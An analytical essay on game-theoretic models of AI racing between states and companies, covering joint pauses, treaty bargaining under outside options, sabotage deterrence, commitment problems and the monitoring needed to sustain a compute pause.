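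The model shows when a joint pause would hold, but it assumes that states want one. Under its payoffs, both states always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, for any lead and any L, because pausing together leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged, removes the 15% danger and carries no penalty for delay. A real pause would postpone medical and economic benefits and might squander a lead.

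The 15% figure is also somewhat doubtful. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in one of which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome. Those answers concern how AI will turn out overall, whereas the figure in the model should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. The same figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If the danger were 1%, the speed advantage would shrink as well, and evenly matched states could still sustain a joint pause once L passed 3.8. The model therefore can't represent a government that thinks racing is both much faster and nearly safe.

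The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the new government AI safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost of lost control (L) is rising. These show that concern spread, but they don't measure L, and most date from 2023 to 2025. President Trump's dismissal of such fears in September 2026 is evidence to the contrary.

### Pacing and racing over time

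Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, account for the benefits lost by slowing down. The two players in their model are companies, though they suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to US–China competition. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, which is also between 0 and 1.

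There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the safety boundary. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard, or risk per unit of time, either stays constant or rises with the company's distance above the boundary. Pacing means advancing along the boundary at speed g.

A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, so when both advance together it grows at α − β. Let r be the rate at which the company discounts future profits and h a constant hazard above the boundary. Starting level on the boundary, with current profit set to 1, each company's payoff is

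pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04, g = 0.5 and time measured in years, pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 and racing is worth 1/(0.06 + h), where h is the hazard. Pacing is better when h exceeds 0.02. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.01 and 9.1 at a hazard of 0.05.

The threshold is a hazard of 0.02 because profits grow by 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing, so pacing gives up two percentage points of growth a year to avoid the hazard. A hazard of 0.02 amounts to about an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. The threshold would be 0.05 if a government expected joint racing to bring growth of 10% a year and discounted the future at more than 10% a year.

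This comparison is between two joint paths, while the paper's equilibrium cutoffs address what each company would do when free to change course. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is also 0.02 here. Below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the boundary is not, because either company can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff by racing forever. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which doesn't depend on β. It is 0.05 when α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, and 0.10 when α = 0.20 and β = 0.16, although α − β is 0.04 in both cases. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

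The middle range resembles a trust game, since both companies prefer the pacing outcome but neither can reach it by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader paces while its rival catches up, but the rival then never slows. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, and this small loss is enough to make it race.

Pacing survives without outside enforcement because each company sees at once when the other speeds up. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a company that cheats can build a lead before the other notices. With α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and a hazard of 0.03, joint pacing can survive a delay in detection of up to 4.8 years, but this falls to about five months with a hazard of 0.021, just above the threshold.

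Timing also matters because a pause doesn't remove the danger from systems that already exist. For two evenly matched companies well above the safety boundary, pausing until safety catches up is better than continuing to race only if the wait is shorter than about 2.6 years at a hazard of 0.03, or 5.9 years at a hazard of 0.05. If states face similar trade-offs, a limit that both would have accepted early could later be worse for both than racing.

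How far this carries over to real training limits depends partly on how well governments can estimate the boundary, which the companies in the model can see. In the model, safety also advances at the same speed whatever anyone does. If safety researchers need access to the newest systems to make progress, slowing training would slow them too, and pacing would be worth less.

### How good a leader's chances would have to be

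Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware guarantees for AI chips, ask when a state would secretly break an agreement. The hardware would let states verify how others use their chips. Each state gets 1 while both comply. A cheat sets off an unrestricted race, which it wins with some probability unless the race ends in catastrophe. Cheating fails to pay when

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning < 1.

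If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the cheat needs a chance of winning above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. Quick detection would probably keep its chances below that. The result is sensitive to the value of winning, however. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 0.56 is enough. The inequality also implies that no chance of winning justifies cheating if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. (The paper prints this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

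The threshold of 0.74 also depends on the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, with both worth 0. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing without a catastrophe were worth 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.61.

The same inequality applies to joining a treaty. At the original values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from the race, so it would refuse a treaty worth 1 to each state. The follower expects only 0.27 from the race, so it could offer the leader concessions worth 0.08 or more, such as access to technology, and still do much better than by racing. In this model the two states together expect 1.35 from the race and 2 from the treaty, and the leader's better odds affect only how they divide the gain.

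### The case for racing

That conclusion depends on winning being worth 1.5, which assumes that a state cares only moderately about gains beyond its present position. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put the figure between 2 and 10. If winning is worth 3, catastrophe has a 5% chance and the leader has a 70% chance of victory, the race is worth 2.0 to the leader and 0.86 to the follower. Their sum exceeds the treaty's total of 2, so no side payment could persuade both to sign, and a government with these beliefs would be rational to refuse.

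A state might also doubt that joint restraint is possible. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous. A state that puts its survival first would therefore build it. The example assumes that the United States holds back alone, and a treaty that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the choice. But a president who expects China to cheat would see little difference between the treaty and holding back alone.

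Delay harms everybody, including people who would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The race also need not last forever. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader already above the safety boundary may do best to race a little further and then pause while its rival catches up. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. If she is right, models that include only the dangers of haste understate the value of racing.

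The weak point in this case is its assumption that the sizes of the prize and the danger are independent. A victory worth 3 to one state would be a disaster for the other, which would have more reason to sabotage or attack the project. If this raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 40%, the race is worth 1.26 to the leader and 0.54 to the follower, for a total of 1.8, and a treaty with concessions is possible again. Racing is easier to defend if the prize is large and the rival either doesn't notice or can't respond, but neither seems likely for the United States and China.

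### Assumptions that the models share

These models have two players, except for *Racing to the Precipice*, which allows more teams. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by the concentration of computing power and talent, but they expect from that earlier model that more players would shrink the range in which a pause is rational. The example with C suggests how long a two-state limit could work. Suppose A and B pace at half speed while C, which is three years of full-speed progress behind, races. C closes the gap by half a year every year and catches up after six years. From then on, C determines the danger, and restraint by A and B no longer reduces it.

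The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Amodei and Trump disagreed in public about whether to slow down, and an election can change which view prevails. A government's time horizon also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience favours racing if the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, because the worst dangers come later. A leader with two years left in office may therefore prefer to race even when the country as a whole would not.

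Nobody has measured the value of winning, the harm from losing control or the benefits of faster progress, so the payoffs in these models are guesses. Fairly small changes in those guesses can move a state from refusing an agreement to signing it. The models are therefore better at showing which beliefs lead to which policy than at predicting what the United States or China will do.

Most of these models also assume that the two sides agree about the danger, which they may not. Suppose in the pacing example that A believes the hazard is 0.01 and B believes it is 0.05. Pacing is worth 12.5 to each. A thinks racing is worth 14.3 and B thinks it is worth 9.1, so A refuses and B would sign. B could still pay A between 1.8 and 3.4 times a year's current profit, and both would consider themselves better off. But A would be paid for appearing unworried, which gives it a reason to play down any fears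 it has.

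## How outside options shape the terms

A state's alternatives to a treaty affect what it gets from the treaty as well as whether it signs. In the example, with C outside for now, a cap on A and B is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, so they have 3 to divide, and side payments allow any division. The two main economic theories of how they would divide it differ on how much a better outside option is worth.

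### Nash's equal split of the surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two bargainers who are rational, know each other's preferences and have equal bargaining skill. He set out conditions that their agreement should meet:

- No other available deal is better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from either side, both gain equally.
- If the two would choose a certain deal from a long list, they still choose it after someone strikes other deals off the list.
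- The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference.

Only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over no deal. If A gets a and B gets b, they maximise

(a − r_A)(b − r_B), where a + b = 3.

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so each state gets the value of its outside option plus half the surplus. If both outside options are worth 0, each state gets 1.5, with A paying B 0.5. If B's option rises to 1, the surplus falls to 2, and B gets 1 + 1 = 2 while A gets 1. Any increase in the value of B's option raises B's payoff by half that increase.

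The rule also works without money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can only swap belongings such as a bat, a pen and a knife. The rule selects a swap that gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each on his own scale, because the product of their gains is 60 and no other swap has a higher one. States that could trade only concessions could apply the rule in the same way.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Suppose B is so averse to the risk of the talks failing that its satisfaction rises only with the square root of its share. The product is then a√b, which is largest when A gets 2 and B gets 1. B gets half a unit less than it would without this aversion, even though its outside option is no worse than A's.

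### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's theory describes the outcome of bargaining but not the haggling that leads to it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the haggling. One party makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or, after a delay, makes a counter-offer.

Suppose each round of delay takes 10% off the value of any deal, and let s be the amount the state making the offer can keep. If B refuses A's offer, B makes the next one and keeps s a round later, which is worth 0.9s to it now. A therefore offers B 0.9s and keeps the rest, so s = 3 − 0.9s. This gives A 1.58 and B 1.42, and B accepts at once. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and each state's share approaches 1.5. This result does not extend to three or more parties.

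A more patient party does better. If A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, A gets 2 and B gets 1 when the rounds are very short. The result is less plausible if each party instead loses a fixed amount per round of delay, because the party that loses less then gets all or nearly all of the 3, however small the difference. The exact shares in these models shouldn't be taken too literally.

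Now suppose that B, after refusing an offer, can leave the talks for good and collect 1 elsewhere. B expects about 1.5 if it stays, so its threat to leave is not credible and the split remains equal. If B could collect 2 elsewhere, it would leave unless A matched that, so A has to offer 2 and keeps 1. An outside option therefore affects the terms only if it is better than the deal its owner would otherwise get, a result known as the outside option principle.

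| B's outside option (A's is 0) | Nash's formula: A / B | Outside option principle: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 / 2 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 1 / 2 |
| 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| More than 3 | no deal | no deal |

### A fallback or an exit

The two columns differ because they assume B benefits from its option at different points in the negotiation. In Nash's formula, B has the option as a fallback until the two agree, so delay hurts B less than it hurts A. Under the outside option principle, B gets nothing while the talks go on and can take the option only by ending them.

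In a strike, any income workers have while it lasts helps them get a better wage, because they can hold out longer. But a permanent job elsewhere helps only if it pays more than the wage they expect to win.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, add the possibility that an outside event ends the talks against both parties' wishes. For governments, this could be an election or a military crisis. Suppose B would get 1 after such a breakdown and A would get 0. If λ is the yearly chance of a breakdown and ρ is the rate at which both states discount the future, B's fallback in Nash's formula is

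λ / (λ + ρ).

With ρ at 5%, a 1% chance of breakdown gives B a fallback of 0.17 and a share of 1.58, while a 10% chance gives it a fallback of 0.67 and a share of 1.83. B's outside option therefore matters more when the talks are more likely to break down. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed that bargaining driven by either impatience or fear of a breakdown approaches Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is slight. The analyst still has to work out what the parties get while the talks continue.

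The outside option principle depends on who can leave and when. It assumes that B has to hear A's offer before leaving, which gives A a last chance to persuade B to stay. If B could leave as soon as A refused B's own offer, B could present that offer as final. The model then has multiple equilibria, and A believes B's threat to leave in only some of them.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two theories by having people bargain with outside options available and comparing their deals with each theory's predictions. They regarded the common practice of putting outside options straight into Nash's formula as naive. The theories differ most clearly when an option is too poor for anyone to take. Such an option should improve its owner's deal under Nash's formula but have no effect under the outside option principle. The principle performed well in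 comparison with Nash's formula.

A later experiment gave the theory less support. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end and which player moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. Together, the experiments support the direction of these effects better than their size, and neither tested governments.

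### What determines a state's option in AI

In the example, the payoff of 0 from an unrestricted race is based on the states' positions when the talks begin. A state's outside option rises above 0 if its position in the race later improves and falls below 0 if its position weakens.

A state's lead or lag is the most obvious influence, because it affects the chance of winning. In the earlier example from Aarne and Petrie, the leader expects 1.08 from racing and the follower expects 0.27, while a treaty would give each of them 1, so the follower has to concede at least 0.08. If the race is an exit, the follower doesn't have to offer more than that, under the outside option principle. If the race is a fallback, Nash's formula gives the leader 1.41 and the follower 0.59, so the follower concedes 0.41, about five times as much.

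The fallback version fits current circumstances better, because the United States and China keep training models while their officials talk. Even a small improvement in either country's position should shift the terms a little. If both paused during the talks, resuming the race would mean leaving the talks, and the leading country's advantage would have less effect on the terms. This gives the country that is behind a reason to ask for an interim pause and the leader a reason to refuse one.

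Access to chips affects how quickly a state can turn money and talent into more capable systems. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced the overseas data centre rule mentioned earlier, which took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the rule works, it makes continued racing worth less to China.

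A state also gets worse terms if it alone comes to see the race as more dangerous. If new evidence of danger lowered the value of racing to −1 for B only, B's share under Nash's formula would fall from 1.5 to 1 and A's would rise to 2. If the evidence lowered the value to −1 for both states, the surplus would rise from 3 to 5, which would make an agreement easier, but each would still get 1.5.

Alternative partners matter most to states like C. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has offered developing countries help with AI, and that at a BRICS summit in New Delhi he proposed an open-source AI community and a cloud platform shared by the group. A BRICS member that could get useful models this way would need more from Washington before it accepted a cap. Even a mediocre platform would improve its terms if it could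 use the platform while negotiating, but if it had to choose one partner permanently, the platform would help only if it were better than the deal on offer. The value of C's outside option also depends on whether A and B would sign without C.

### Improving one's own option or worsening a rival's

Under Nash's formula, A's share is

(3 + r_A − r_B) / 2,

so A gains 0.5 either by raising its own option by 1 or by lowering B's by 1. These actions have opposite effects on the chance of agreement. Raising A's option cuts the surplus from 3 to 2, while lowering B's increases it to 4. A state that wants a treaty on good terms might therefore prefer to weaken its rival's option, as long as this doesn't reduce the value of the treaty itself.

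Nash's 1950 paper leaves this tactic out because it assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which is false of an arms race. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then divide the surplus over that outcome. Suppose A threatens chip controls that would lower B's payoff by 1 and, by hurting A's own chip companies, lower A's by 0.2. If B believes the threat, A gets 1.9 instead of 1.5, even if A never imposes the controls.

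But the threat has to be binding, because A would hurt itself by carrying it out. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the theory means little without such commitments, and that game theorists have followed Thomas Schelling in doubting how often people can make them. Commitments also carry a risk, which DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* shows for AI agents rather than states. If two parties lock in demands that add up to more than there is to divide, each has to carry out whatever it said it would do without a deal.

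Controls already in force don't depend on a credible threat, but they invite retaliation. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and warned of countermeasures. If A and B each lowered the other's outside option by 1, their shares wouldn't change, but both would be worse off if the talks failed.

The formula also assumes that the outcome without a deal is fixed before bargaining begins. But in a race, both states can speed up, slow down or impose new controls in every month without a treaty. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, added a game that the parties play while they disagree to Rubinstein's model, and found that the resulting model can have several equilibria. Rational states could therefore arrive at different terms from the same starting position, depending on what each expects the other to do while they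 disagree.

### Building up before the talks

If better outside options bring better terms, states have a reason to improve those options before negotiating. Suppose A and B can each raise their own fallback from 0 to 1 by spending 0.4 on extra data centres and stockpiled chips. Under Nash's formula, their payoffs after subtracting any such spending are as follows.

| | B does not build up | B builds up |
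|---|---|---|
| A does not build up | A 1.5, B 1.5 | A 1.0, B 1.6 |
| A builds up | A 1.6, B 1.0 | A 1.1, B 1.1 |

Each state does better by building up, whatever the other does. If both build up, they still divide the 3 equally, but have spent 0.8 between them to get the same terms. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the treaty can't solve it because the states build up before they sign.

The build-up can waste more than money. If it includes training more capable systems, part of the danger the cap was supposed to prevent will already exist when the states sign. The cap will then be worth less, so the 3 will shrink too.

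Under the outside option principle, however, a state that spends 0.4 to raise its exit option from 0 to 1 gains nothing, because it already expects 1.5. Raising the option to 2 would improve its share by 0.5, so only a large build-up could be worthwhile in this case. How much states waste before the talks therefore depends on whether they are improving a fallback or an exit. More data centres improve a state's position in a race that is already under way, so they improve its fallback, which states are more tempted to build up.

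Building up an outside option can also sour the relationship. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option before bargaining with a buyer. If both cared only about money, the investment should have left the seller better off. The results broadly supported the researchers' prediction that buyers would become less generous if they saw the investment as opportunistic. President Trump seems to have had a similar reaction in mind in November. US media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, and he told reporters that he didn't think you would want to "insult China just before you get there". The US government still tightened one set of controls that week.

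Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that a better option can even hurt the party that holds it, for purely strategic reasons. A seller doesn't know how much a buyer wants the goods. A buyer who values them little can prove it by holding out, since an eager buyer would lose more from the delay. If the seller can leave and sell elsewhere, holding out becomes a less useful signal. Eager buyers then sometimes hold out too, and the seller ends up worse off than without the option. Something similar could happen to A if it can't tell how badly B wants a cap. Once A makes clear that it is ready to leave, it can infer less from B's reluctance.

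### Sabotage as the alternative to a deal

A state that can't win the AI race may still be able to stop its rival from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers may soon deter each other from destabilising AI projects, because such projects are vulnerable to sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing this dynamic rather than advocating attacks, and they propose ways to keep it stable.

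MAIM bears on bargaining because it concerns what states get without a treaty. If it is right, they would not get an unrestricted race, because rivals would disable a project before it succeeded. The effect on a treaty depends on what the threat leads to. The payoffs below are again invented, and the terms follow Nash's formula.

| Situation without a treaty | A's payoff | B's payoff | Surplus from a treaty | Treaty terms: A / B |
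|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Each sabotages the other | −1 | −1 | 5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Only B can sabotage | −1 | 0 | 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Threats restrain both without attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 / 1.5 |

States have more to gain from a treaty if they expect attacks. A treaty adds less if the threat of attack alone makes both sides hold back, because they already have much of the restraint it would provide. Deterrence could therefore make a treaty more or less likely. A follower that is good at sabotage can also use it to offset a leader's advantage in the race.

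*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a regime of this kind a possible default. It describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and could sabotage it. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against North Korea's. These were campaigns against weaker or wartime opponents rather than mutual deterrence between great powers, and North Korea built its weapons anyway.

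*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides but questions whether it would last. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

This objection is serious because A can ignore a threat that B would not carry out. Suppose B would lose 2 if A succeeded. B would readily carry out a covert cyberattack that prevented this loss and left it only 0.2 worse off. But it would be unlikely to launch missiles at a nuclear power if it expected to lose 5 in the resulting war. A would know this and could go ahead. The no-deal payoffs would then move back towards those of a race, unless B feared A's success so much that it was willing to risk war. MAIM therefore gives B a strong bargaining position only while B has a means of attack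 that it would use.

### When better options leave no deal

Better outside options can't improve a state's terms indefinitely. Suppose A's outside option is worth 1 and B's, r_B, starts at 0. Under Nash's formula, B gets 1 + r_B/2.

| B's outside option | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.2 | −0.2 | no deal | no deal |

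B's share rises with its outside option until that option is worth 2. At that point the two reservation values add up to the whole 3, so only one division is acceptable to both. If B's option is worth more than 2, no agreement is possible, because A would have to accept less than 1 to satisfy B. The outside option principle divides the surplus differently but leads to the same limit.

With B's option at 1.8, an agreement is still possible but already fragile, because only 0.2 of surplus is left and modest inspection costs or a small mistake about the value of the cap would use it up. If both options really are that good, little is lost when the talks fail.

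The loss is greater if the states have overestimated their options. Suppose A believes that its lead in computing power makes continued racing worth 2 to it, and B believes that its progress in catching up makes racing worth 1.5. Their demands add up to 3.5, so they can't agree on a division of 3. Yet if each state's advantage in the race comes at the other's expense, they can't both be right. If racing is really worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, failing to agree loses them a surplus of 1.5.

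The United States and China could be in this position, since, as Chris McGuire observed, one leads and the other is close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire also suggested that the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship can accommodate, VOA reported. Such a limit would be consistent with a small or empty zone of agreement on AI, but also with each government overestimating what it can achieve without a deal.

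## How time and verification change the zone

Even if A and B find terms that leave both better off than racing, neither will sign if it thinks the other will no longer keep them in two years.

### Deals that both want and neither can trust

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one would have a reason to break the deal and no higher authority could enforce it. This can happen even when neither side has private information.

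In his illustration, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a betrayal may not be alive to retaliate.

For states, the size of the problem depends on the advantage of moving first. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A's share is x. A wins a war with probability p_f if it attacks first and p_s if B does. War costs them c_A and c_B. Neither has a reason to attack as long as

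p_f − c_A ≤ x ≤ p_s + c_B.

In this example, each cost is 0.15. If moving first brings no advantage and both probabilities are 0.5, any share from 0.35 to 0.65 prevents war. If the attacker wins 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. At 70% the range disappears, because A needs at least 0.55 and B will leave it at most 0.45. Both would still be better off with an even split than with a war, but neither could rely on the other to respect it.

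Secret training resembles a first strike if a head start is decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every peaceful bargain. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, had until then lived at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of peaceful bargains and so make other obstacles to agreement worse.

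Gradual changes in power also cause commitment problems. Suppose a cap produces benefits worth 3 a year for two years, which A and B divide. B is building data centres, and in the second year it will be able to get 2.5 by breaking the cap, so it will then accept nothing less. A can therefore expect at most 3 in the first year and 0.5 in the second, or 3.5 in total. If A could get 4 by racing now, while its lead is large, it will refuse to sign.

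Yet if B would get nothing from that race, it would promise A 2.2 in each year and keep 0.8. Both would be better off, but B would break the promise in the second year. Fearon explains preventive war in the same way: it happens because the rising state cannot bind itself, not simply because it is growing.

### Why lasting agreements are harder to settle

States that care more about the distant future are more likely to keep an agreement, because they lose more if cheating ends cooperation. However, *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon's 1998 article, shows that these states also have more reason to hold out for better terms. In its model, two states prefer either of two deals to none but disagree about which is better, so each waits for the other to concede.

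Suppose each state gains 6 a year from its favourite deal and 5 a year from the other. If both discount the future at 10% a year, they take an average of one year to agree and have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. At 5%, the average is two years and the chance is 39%. More patient states take longer because the better deal is worth more to them in total and another month of waiting matters less. States agree sooner if the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time.

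These figures describe the slowest outcomes in the model. In other outcomes, one side may concede at once. The figures also depend on the model allowing only two deals. When states can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, they usually settle immediately, as in Rubinstein's model. But private information can bring the delay back, because a state may hold out to prove that it needs better terms.

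After the states agree, each can cheat before the other notices. Suppose they share gains of 1 a year, a cheat instead gets 1.5 a year until the other notices, and each then loses 1 a year permanently. With discounting at 10%, an even split deters cheating if detection takes no more than 9.2 years. If one state's share is 0.2, its cheating must be detected within 6.5 years, because it has less to lose. A treaty that strongly favours A therefore needs faster detection of cheating by B.

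The early Cold War gives this account some support. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and there was little serious bargaining over arms. But US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also had a reason to wait. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. In 1963 the two powers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each could easily detect a violation. Once satellites could observe missile sites, the two sides mainly disputed which missiles to count and how many each could have. One case is not enough to confirm the account, however, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred the arms race to any agreement they could have reached.

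If governments expect that no agreement would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a cap, which could therefore reflect doubts about verification as much as a lack of acceptable terms.

### The least and the most monitoring

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates when monitoring can make a pause hold without costing more than the pause is worth. A leader and a follower agree to stop capability research while continuing safety research, but either could keep training in secret. The model has four payoffs, on a scale where a race is worth 1 rather than 0.

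| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it trains and the other does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both train | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other trains | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe times the value of what survives, minus the cost of training or pausing. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the states share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state trains, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

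The two states choose a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect cheating. The response window, w, is the time a state has to react before its rival's secret training becomes decisive. If inspectors detect the cheating within this window, the other state restarts its own training and the cheater gets only the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2.

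The probability of escaping detection for w months is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Let b be the gain from a successful breakout over a race, here 2.2, and g the gain from cooperation over a race, here 1.5. Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln(b/g) / w = 0.383 / w.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319, which gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive, because it gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

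There is also a limit to how much monitoring the states will accept. Each pays a cost k, here 27, per unit of monitoring, and will not spend more than it gains from cooperation:

m ≤ g / k = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556.

An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters both states is no more than the most that both will pay for. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, deterrence costs more than the pause is worth. If it is longer, the states can sustain a pause, but they may still race because racing remains an equilibrium.

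### A pause that runs out of time

The response window shrinks during the pause. Training stops but chips keep accumulating, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it takes less time to reach the leader's level.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Most that both will pay for |
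|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 0.0556 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 |

The states can sustain cooperation until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each state with a payoff of 0.699, less than the 1.0 it gets from a race. No level of monitoring is then acceptable, even though the leader is exactly as far ahead as when the pause began.

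The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the conditions. It comes earlier, in month 10.9, if either the leader needs two months to restart its training or computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A verified commitment by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would extend cooperation to month 25.5. The effect of computing growth suggests that a treaty would last longer if it limited the accumulation of chips as well as their use in training.

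Almost all the inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the catastrophe probabilities, the costs, the leader's fixed 12-month window, and the values of survival and control, and says there was no evidence to guide the choice of those values. The follower's six-month lag and initial 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. The model calculates from these how the catch-up time shrinks. If the leader's window shrinks in a similar way, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

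A less obvious assumption is that the follower's breakout is decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the same simulation, the leader can wait out the full pause, restart, and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that achievement mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, so the follower's clock would not matter. The 18.9-month figure therefore assumes that even a temporary lead is dangerous.

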